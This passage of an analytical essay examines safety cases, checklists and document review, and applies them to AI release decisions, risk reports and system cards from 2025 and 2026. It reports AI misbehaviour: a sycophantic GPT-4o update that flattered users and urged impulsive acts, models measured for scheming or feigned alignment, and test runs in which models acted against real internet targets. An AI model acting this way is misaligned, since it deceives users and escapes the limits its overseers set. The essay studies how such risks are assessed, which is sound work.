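Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more basic objection in a 2011 paper. She argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because an engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for signs that it is. The Nimrod safety case fits this description closely. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

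The bias may also spread to the regulator, who reads the developer's argument and starts to think the same way. In *NYTimes*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) doubted this. He asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf didn't suffer from it "in spades". The panel on the 737 MAX later reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did this work. This makes civil aviation a less convincing counterexample, although pressure from an employer isn't confirmation bias. The finding also suggests that getting rid of safety cases would not end biased approvals.

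Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, replied to Leveson in a review with the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He agreed that confirmation bias matters and said this is why Britain and Australia rely on a regulator to challenge each offshore safety case rigorously. He thought Leveson had given the regulator's challenge too little attention and had relied too heavily on the example of the Nimrod. Wilkinson was defending his own work, since he had worked on Britain's offshore regime in the 1990s and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator.

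Leveson and Wilkinson disagreed most sharply about accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson pointed out that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim. But the British figures he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime, so they can't show what changed when it was introduced. The industry also made many other changes after Piper Alpha, any of which could have reduced accidents.

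Disasters are too rare to show whether safety cases reduce the risk. Suppose a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen every 25 years on average without safety cases, and every 50 years with them. The chance of going 25 years with no such disaster would then be about 37% without safety cases and 61% with them. So even if safety cases had halved the risk, 25 years with no disaster would favour them by odds of less than two to one.

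Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra of the regime's perceived benefits. It found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were more mixed. These findings are mostly impressions, but they suggest that people may learn more from writing a safety case than from reading one. If so, companies lose much of the benefit when they hand the writing to consultants.

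In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the method's value as poor. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate its value. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews. They think asking whether safety cases "work" is the wrong question, because the money could go to other safety work. They propose comparing a safety case with a detailed list of hazards and the standard paperwork for aircraft software, then counting software-related safety incidents over five years.

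They also discuss a theory that a safety case needs more argument and evidence when the problem and the solution are unfamiliar. A more rigorous argument might add almost nothing for ordinary aircraft brakes but prevent incidents with an aircraft that taxis by itself. Nobody has tested this theory either. If it is right, a single page limit for all systems would be a mistake.

### Safety work that can't change anyone's mind

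Safety work can reassure people without giving them good grounds for confidence, as happened with the Nimrod. Rae and Alexander (2017) call this "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. One sign of it is that no likely result of the work would have changed anyone's mind.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an aircraft has a deadly flaw. A good analysis clears 99% of sound aircraft and only 30% of flawed ones, so if this aircraft passes, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3%. A poor analysis clears 99% of sound aircraft and 95% of flawed ones. A pass then lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.6%, but the people in charge may feel just as reassured, or even more so if the poor analysis is longer.

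Planting errors in safety cases could measure how often reviewers let flawed ones through, as the BMJ's trials did for medical papers, but such tests are hard to find. Researchers have collected examples of bad reasoning in real safety arguments, which shows that errors get past reviewers but not how often. Others have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in an argument. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they usually support their methods with an example that gives a plausible answer, rather than with a controlled experiment.

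The Nimrod errors would make good test material. The table gives a rough judgement, made in hindsight, of what would have exposed each one.

| Error | A shorter document | Crews and maintainers as co-authors | A reviewer looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire suppression system that didn't exist | No | Yes | Only by inspecting the aircraft or its drawings |
| Hot pipe "only in use at engine start" | No | Yes | Only by asking a crew |
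| Fuel leaks rated improbable | No | Yes | Yes, from maintenance records |
| Missing route for overflowing fuel | No | Probably | Possibly, from incident records |
| 40% of hazards left open | Yes, if it had to give the figure | Probably not | Yes, by reading the reports |

Crews and maintainers are best placed to find these errors, because most were about the aircraft rather than the logic. Lord Cullen heard similar evidence in his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, where a railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". But many operators may also have believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and people rarely like arguing that their own equipment should be grounded. An independent reviewer has more reason than the operators to act on what they know about the aircraft.

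Judging by the table, brevity matters less than Haddon-Cave's complaints about length might suggest. A 30-page Nimrod safety case would have helped mainly indirectly, because air crews would have been more likely to find it and correct it. The full safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

### Safety cases for AI models

AI researchers began to adapt safety cases for the most capable models in 2024. They usually break a claim such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe" into smaller claims about particular dangers. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company, arguing that it could not steal sensitive data. The evidence would come from a red team, testers who play the attacker by building models that try to steal data despite the company's safeguards.

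The argument depends on three further claims: the red team brought out the model's full abilities, the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and the company is cautious when it extrapolates from the test to real use. If a reader is 90% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 73%. A summary that reports only the red team's success rate would hide most of this uncertainty.

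Also in 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined how to express confidence in an argument that a model can't give much help with cyberattacks. They used "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. In the lift example, "the tests used an empty lift" is a defeater. They found it hard to put trustworthy numbers on confidence, but thought trying could improve the safety case. They also suggested ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first. A page listing the unresolved defeaters would be useful to an executive, and much harder to write complacently than a page of reasons why the model is safe.

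Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to start too late, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. They write that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds at the engines are only one step. They want a safety case to start before training and continue until the company retires the model. They also found a published example in which a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

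Their own example starts from the claim that a model will not lead to a catastrophe and considers two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer must show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. As an example of reducing a risk, they mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. That work cut a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept the remaining risk. But an agent that misbehaved in 1% of a million tasks would do so 10,000 times, so the developer would still need to argue that none of these could be disastrous.

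Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases deserve a place in AI because they come from industries that know how to manage danger, and that this reason disappears if AI companies drop those industries' methods. That is reasonable, but Habli, a coauthor, is also one of the three York researchers who found little evidence that the original methods work. AI companies should probably copy the parts with a plausible mechanism, such as starting early and involving the people who know the system, without assuming that the methods as a whole have been shown to work.

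The two sides also disagree about risk cases, partly because they use the term differently. Haddon-Cave's risk case was a slimmer safety case under a new name, which the military would write itself instead of leaving to industry. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that a separate team should write a risk case arguing that a model is too dangerous, and that a regulator should read it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the ministry rejected risk cases. The objection is a good one about Haddon-Cave's proposal but weak against Clymer's, which directly addresses confirmation bias. A developer such as Anthropic, which already sets out the arguments in its risk reports as numbered claims, could give those claims to an opposing team to challenge.

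The opposing team would need time as well as access. BAE Systems and the ministry spent nearly four years on the Nimrod's safety case, whereas Anthropic has released new models three weeks apart. At that pace, nobody can write and challenge a safety case from scratch for every release. The developer would have to keep a single safety case up to date throughout training and show the opposing team what had changed.

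## Do checklists catch problems or only record that boxes were ticked?

A checklist is much quicker to complete than a safety case, so a company could go through one before every release. Experiments in surgery and software engineering suggest that checklists work well as reminders of steps people already know to take. They are much less help to someone searching a document for an unknown fault.

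### Surgical checklists

In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. Teams using it pause three times during an operation to confirm basics such as the patient's identity and whether any sponges are missing. The study compared patients before and after eight hospitals adopted the list. The hospitals were in eight cities with very different economic circumstances, according to *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel in hospitals*. Complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

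Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, which performed more than 200,000 procedures in those periods. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

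The checklist may still have prevented some deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the 2009 study.

One possible explanation is that the 2009 result was partly an illusion. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Hospitals that improve are also more likely to publish their results. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals, so some of the six could have reported a success in good faith when their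 improvement was due to chance.

Another explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported their own use of the list, and after June 2010 reported use across the province never fell below 98%. The Hospitalist covered an editorial on the study by Lucian Leape of Harvard under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose lists were complete, but staff may be most likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the hospitals in the 2009 study improved without following every item, so incomplete use can't be the whole explanation.

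Making the checklist compulsory may also have affected the results. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early did not gain more than those that waited, as they should have if enthusiasm made the difference. Scotland introduced the checklist in all its acute hospitals, and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths, with no such improvement among non-surgical patients. The checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to it, but a nationwide rollout can evidently succeed.

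Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was less than half that of the hospitals in the 2009 study, and about 61% of its procedures were day surgery.

In 2014 Urbach and colleagues wrote that no randomised trial had shown a benefit. A year later Arvid Haugen and colleagues published one from two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The checklist probably prevents complications when people use it properly, but a record that they used it is weak evidence that they used it properly.

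Alexander Arriaga and colleagues removed that doubt in a 2013 trial by watching what teams did. Seventeen operating-room teams from three institutions faced 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or a massive haemorrhage. The researchers randomly assigned each team to manage half of its crises with checklists and half from memory, according to *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the lists and 23% without them, Becker's ASC reported in *Study Surgical Checklists Improve Safety in OR Crises*.

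That is a large effect, although the trial measured completed steps, not survival. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led it, had also written a book in favour of checklists. Crises suit checklists unusually well because experts already know the right steps and a frightened team may forget one. Reviewing a system card is different because nobody can list a problem, such as testers having had only two days, before knowing about it.

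### Looking for faults in a specification

Software engineers have run experiments that are closer to document review. Before they write a program, they often write a requirements specification, which describes what the program must do. In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili compared three ways of searching these specifications for faults, using 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

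Reviewers worked in teams of three. Those who read freely received only a description of the kinds of fault to look for. Members of the checklist teams also received the same list of detailed questions, similar to "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each person had a different kind of fault to find and a procedure for finding it. One member looked for inconsistent data, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. The researchers call these procedures "scenarios", but they are essentially assigned questions. One procedure had the reviewer identify the program's required precision and response time, so the reviewer could not continue if the specification left them out.

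The two documents described a system for monitoring water levels (24 pages, 42 known faults) and a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). These faults had arisen naturally, unlike the errors in the BMJ's tests of journal reviewers. Reviewers had two hours to read each document before their team met. The table shows the average share of known faults that a team reported.

| Reviewers and document | Free reading | Checklist | Assigned questions |
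|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water levels | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water levels | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Teams with assigned questions found the most faults in every row, even though their questions covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Students with assigned questions found more of the faults they were looking for and about as many of the others, so focusing on one kind did not make them miss more of the others. Checklist teams did no better than teams that read freely, and among professionals they did significantly worse.

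The professional figures come from only six teams, so each is an average of two results. Another weakness is that teams that started with assigned questions had to keep using them for the second document, because the researchers feared that the procedures would influence their later reading. Porter and Votta acknowledge that these teams might have been more able.

On average, team meetings did not increase the number of faults found. The professionals first noticed 5.0% of the faults during a meeting, but they left another 6.7%, which one of them had already found alone, out of the meeting's findings. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of reporting a fault, or that the reviewer could no longer reconstruct it. A company that passes on only the agreed findings of a review meeting may also lose problems that individual reviewers found, so it should keep their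 individual lists.

### Mixed replications

Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio used the same documents in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no advantage for assigned questions. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises this and other experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Did assigned questions beat the alternatives? |
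|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 students | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | 30 students | No |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18 professionals | Yes |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50 students | Only for cruise control |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24 students | No |

A meta-analysis of these five experiments found that their effect sizes varied too much to treat the experiments as measuring the same thing. Participants in the two successful American experiments knew the technical notation better and were probably more familiar with cruise control, which was then less common in European cars. Either difference might explain the variation, but nobody could test this with the existing data.

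In a related method, reviewers read as a future user, designer or tester of the program. Three experiments found that this worked better than free reading. But at NASA, individual reviewers improved only on general documents, not on the kind the agency itself used, and in a Maryland experiment the most experienced reviewers did not improve significantly. Regnell and colleagues then tested whether the three roles led people to different faults, which is the reason for assigning them, and found no significant difference with ten students in each role.

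It is also unclear whether reviewers need a step-by-step procedure. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, gave 43 graduate students either procedures or short checklists, both written for a particular role. The two worked equally well, and the students were happier with the checklists. So the problem with the checklist in the 1995 experiment may have been that it was long, general and the same for everyone.

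None of the experiments that compared a general checklist with free reading of these specifications found that the checklist helped. A plausible reason is that a tired reviewer can answer "yes" to "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" without looking at a single interface. The evidence is more favourable for program code, where *Less is More* (2022) cites earlier findings that general checklists improve inspections. In its own experiment, asking developers to concentrate on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the code.

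### How much people can inspect at once

Inspection records also offer some evidence on length. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, Sherif and Hops analysed 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory between 1987 and 1990. The more pages a team covered in one inspection, the fewer defects it found per page. The laboratory limited meetings to two hours and advised teams to cover no more than 40 pages in each. The average inspection covered 35 pages and took 27.7 hours of staff time.

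At that rate, a 300-page system card would need eight meetings and about 235 hours of work. This is feasible for a company or a regulator but hardly for a customer, so most readers skim the card faster than the laboratory would have accepted for a test plan.

These records come from ordinary work, not an experiment, and nobody knew how many defects each document contained. Teams may have gone faster through documents that had fewer defects. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, looked at a larger set of NASA inspections. Teams that kept to the recommended number of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, compared with 6.5 for the others. But the difference came from the older projects. In inspections from 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, which do not differ significantly, though only 23 of those inspections had kept to the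 recommended pace.

Inspections that kept to the recommended pace also took more staff time and found fewer defects per hour. The extra time may be worth spending to find a fault that could destroy a spacecraft, but not to find a spelling mistake in a manual. Shull and Seaman doubt that any single set of rules can make inspections both thorough and efficient.

### Safety clutter

Checklists tend to grow because adding a requirement is easier than removing one. In 2018 the safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. They wrote that clutter builds up when organisations duplicate checks, apply a rule for one dangerous job to many harmless ones, or specify a task in more detail than it needs.

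AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports the same imbalance on building sites. After a serious accident, companies often imposed blanket requirements, even on work where the risk wasn't present. Other practices had outlived their purpose, and one safety coordinator described a policy as "generic and outdated" but still in force. Some were based on a mistaken assumption, such as that a company's total injury rate is a reliable guide to its risk of serious injuries, when a site with few minor injuries can still be close to a serious accident.

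Clutter takes time from useful checks. A reviewer with an hour and 20 items has three minutes for each, but one minute if the list grows to 60. Rae and colleagues also argue that clutter makes people cynical and encourages "surface compliance", where they complete the form but ignore its purpose. Ontario's near-perfect checklist records might be an example, although nobody has shown that.

It is hard to tell a useless checklist item from a precaution against something rare. If a check prevents one disaster in 20 years, the people who carry it out will nearly always see it achieve nothing. Their complaints are therefore a good reason to examine an item, but not a sufficient reason to delete it. A company could record why it added each item and what result would justify dropping it.

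### Scoring system cards

Several projects now use checklists to assess AI companies' documentation. The AI Transparency Atlas, published in December 2025, uses language models to collect a developer's public documents and score how complete they are. It covers 23 topics and gives the most weight to safety tests and critical risks. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

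The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items, including facts about their training data and computing power. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. xAI was at the bottom of this index but near the top of another list in the same month, mainly because the two covered different items. Readers therefore learn little from a score unless they know what was on the list.

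Both projects mostly measure disclosure. A company can earn a point for reporting a fact whether the fact is reassuring or alarming. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but readers can easily mistake the score for a measure of safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to judging quality because a panel of experts reads the evidence and grades each company's practices. In December 2025, no company received an overall grade above C+. But outsiders can't easily reproduce these grades, and a different panel might be more generous.

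A company could get a high completeness score without telling readers much. Suppose an index awards one point for each of 23 topics. Company A writes a bland sentence on every topic, such as "We tested our filter against skilled attackers, and it stopped most attempts." Company B covers only 15 topics, but it reports that its filter failed in three of forty attempts, that testing was limited to two days and that one tester had doubts. Company A scores 100% and company B 65%, although only company B has given readers a reason to hesitate about deployment. A language model could write company A's 23 sentences in a minute. Detailed scoring criteria make this harder, but companies can also use them to work out exactly what to write.

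The best defence of these indices is that readers can't evaluate a test the company never mentions. A missing item is strong evidence of a gap, though companies can complete an item without doing the work well. For example, most of the reports Staufer, Yang and colleagues scored gave no information on how companies chose and paid their testers, which was clear without judging any tests. Scores also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one stops publishing something, as long as the list of items stays the same. The Transparency Index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but its researchers had also changed the items, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive.

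An index could follow the software experiments and ask scorers to extract an answer instead of confirming that a section exists. "Does the card report a test of the filter?" would become "What was the attackers' highest success rate, and how long did they have?" Company A would get no points for its sentence, because a scorer couldn't answer either part from it. Since the replications were mixed, someone should first plant a few serious omissions in system cards and test whether scorers with such questions notice more of them than scorers with yes-or-no questions.

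## What have long reports and short summaries done in AI release decisions?

A high disclosure score doesn't show whether anyone acted on the information. Outsiders can judge that only if they know what people wrote about a model, who read it and when, and what they then decided. AI companies rarely publish all of this, but four cases from 2025 and 2026 give part of the answer. In two of them, a warning reached the people in charge before release. Testers' vague unease in one case didn't stop a general release, but a clear technical finding in the other did. The other two cases are long risk reports from which outsiders learned a great deal about models already in use.

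### An update with good scores

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28 and explained the failure four days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One was an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking of its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects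 such as emotional reliance, but it did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before launch.

The testers' unease reached the people who made the decision, so a shorter report would not have helped. OpenAI says it weighed this unease against the good scores and launched because users had liked the model. The testers were overruled because they had only a feeling to report, while numbers supported launching.

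But those numbers could hardly have revealed the problem, because people often enjoy flattery. In an invented example, 5% of updates are badly sycophantic. Users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the sound ones, while testers feel uneasy about 50% of the sycophantic updates and 10% of the sound ones. If users like an update, the chance that it is badly sycophantic rises slightly, from 5% to 5.6%. If testers are also uneasy about it, and the two signals are independent, the chance is about 23%, which would justify at least a few more days of testing.

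The real figures could be less favourable to the testers. OpenAI wrote its account in hindsight and didn't say how many earlier updates had also felt "off" but turned out fine. If testers complained about every update, the company had some reason to discount their complaints.

Outsiders had almost nothing to read about this update. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, but it expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce the change in advance and put too little in the release notes. By April 27, users' reactions had made the problem clear, and the company reversed its decision within four days of starting the rollout.

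OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the scores look good, and to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates. The first promise matters more for the launch decision because testers no longer have to prove their case with numbers. The engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia had faced a similar burden.

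### The finding that kept Mythos Preview back

The 2026 warning that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws was much more concrete. Anthropic had six weeks to decide against a general release, between the model's first wide internal use and the announcement.

Anthropic's formal risk assessment gave no reason to withhold the model. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and the company rated none of them above "low". It wrote that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would remain low even if everyone could use the model. Cyberattacks are not among the four, so someone who considered only those categories could have approved a general release. The system card has 31 pages on the tests tied to the policy and a seven-page chapter on cyber abilities.

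The published card can't have influenced the decision, because it came out on the same day. The people who decided must have relied on test results and internal write-ups. The card was more useful for judging the decision afterwards, partly because Anthropic was frank about the weaknesses in its evidence. Anthropic disclosed that, late in the evaluation, it had discovered some oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also wrote that it increasingly had to rely on staff impressions and noisy trends because the model did so well on the most objective tests.

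Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Fable 5 is identical to Mythos 5 except for broader filters that block dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only. The cyber finding therefore delayed the general release of a model this capable until Anthropic had safeguards it considered adequate.

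### "Very low" in February

Anthropic had less evidence about another of the four risks, automated research. The fear is that AI will speed up research, including research on AI, so much that it upsets the balance of power or people lose control. In its February 2026 risk report, the first under the new version of its policy, Anthropic covered this risk in five pages. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "very low".

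The executive summary is also five pages long, and nearly all of it is a table with one column for each risk. The table below compares the summary's column on automated research with the body of the report.

| Subject | Executive summary | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to automate research | "Far from" full automation | Far from full automation, but perhaps close to entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks |
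| Tests | Current methods are reaching their limits | At or near the top score on most tasks in one set; 0.613 on another, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability |
| Staff survey | Not mentioned | None of 16 staff thought the model met the threshold |
| Pace of progress | Not mentioned | Probably steady, but with "low confidence" |
| Rating | "Very low" | "Very low" |

The summary doesn't contradict the body, but it omits that the model had passed one of the tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability and that the rating depended heavily on a survey of 16 employees.

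The format allowed Anthropic to express doubt. In the same table, it rated the risk from new weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and the two remaining risks as "very low but not negligible". Only the rating for automated research had no qualifier. A more informative entry would have been "Very low, but with less confidence, because our tests are nearing the limit of their usefulness and we relied on a survey of 16 staff."

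In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that five of the 16 staff it surveyed had at first not chosen "unlikely" when asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The company contacted those five and decided that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The body of the risk report left out these initial answers and gave the result as "none of the participants", and the executive summary omitted the survey entirely.

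### Nine weeks for five pages

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Most of METR's objections were to the staff survey, in which the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so even 16 identical answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

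The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and in the most important table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR worried that this could pressure them, although it saw no sign that this had happened. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

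METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a whole field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report, which did not adequately support the rating.

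METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which went on the market in February. METR began the review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and published on May 8. Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview a month earlier, and METR noted that its review did not apply to that model.

Anthropic avoided this delay when it released its pilot report on misalignment (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with an internal review and one by METR, so readers could see the claims and the objections side by side. That report, too, covered models already in use. The table shows how long readers waited for METR's opinion of later documents, including the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March.

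| Anthropic's document | Date | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on misalignment | October 28, 2025 | Same day |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 |
| Risk report, section on automated research | February 2026 | May 8, 2026 |
| Second risk report | August 14, 2026 | November 2026 |

The nine weeks overstate the work involved, since part of that time went on exchanging drafts and both sides were still trying out the process. But the section was only five pages long, and METR needed unpublished material, such as the survey questions, to assess it. Even with unlimited time, a reader could not have discovered from the report alone that "unlikely" was the lowest possible answer.

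The review did lead to a small correction. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had never answered the question, and published a second version of its review that accounted for this change. METR also recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It had given Anthropic no reason to withdraw Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not withdraw it.

### The 186 pages of August

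Anthropic's second risk report covers the period up to July 15, 2026 and is 186 pages long, compared with just over 100 for the first. Most press coverage, including Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), focused on one change of rating, from "very low" to "low", for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

Anthropic raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of the long argument in that chapter. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, written by a security blogger, identifies the main incident as a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had removed Mythos 5's usual safeguards and given it internet access. Between July 25 and 28, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model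 took action against real targets on the internet. The runs took place after the cut-off date for Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published.

Changing the rating before the argument was sensible, because these incidents were a reason to doubt the argument. But it left readers with an argument that didn't support the rating. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noticed another mismatch. One of the eight claims put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that its overall rating of "very low" covered only accidental misalignment. Mowshowitz himself leaned towards "medium", but didn't think anyone had strictly defined the three terms.

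The report has no chapter on cybersecurity because the policy's four risks don't include it, and a gap is easy to miss when the template has no place for the topic. Yet cyber findings kept Mythos Preview from general release in April and raised the misalignment rating in August.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in section 4.5.8.2.2. Anthropic revealed there that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, had not run on any traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges during that time. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, which helps to explain why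 the gap lasted eleven months.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. That is reassuring if Sonnet 5 rarely misses a dangerous conversation. But Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

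Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections in the executive summary of its February report. At the time, tens of thousands of contractors were using the models without these classifier guards, and only outside vendors had vetted those contractors. In section 4.6.1 of its August report, the company revised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

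Changing the length of the February report would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms a possible source of risk. The Nimrod's safety case had similarly relied on a fire suppression system that the bay didn't have. Someone could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's assessment by sending a forbidden request through a contractor's account.

Ratings can also stay the same while their meaning changes. Anthropic rated the risk from new biological and chemical weapons "low" in both February and August, but in between it changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic had warned in its April system card that it would probably revise the wording, because on a very literal reading many models already gave significant help. The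 new threshold may well be better, but anyone who compared only the two ratings would have missed the change.

### Worth reading but hard to check

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic risk reports but changed his mind after reading the August one. He found almost all of its 186 pages "meaningfully new". The security blogger thought the risk ratings were the least interesting part and valued the accounts of particular incidents because they contained specific claims that could turn out to be false. A summary that gave only the ratings would have left out those accounts.

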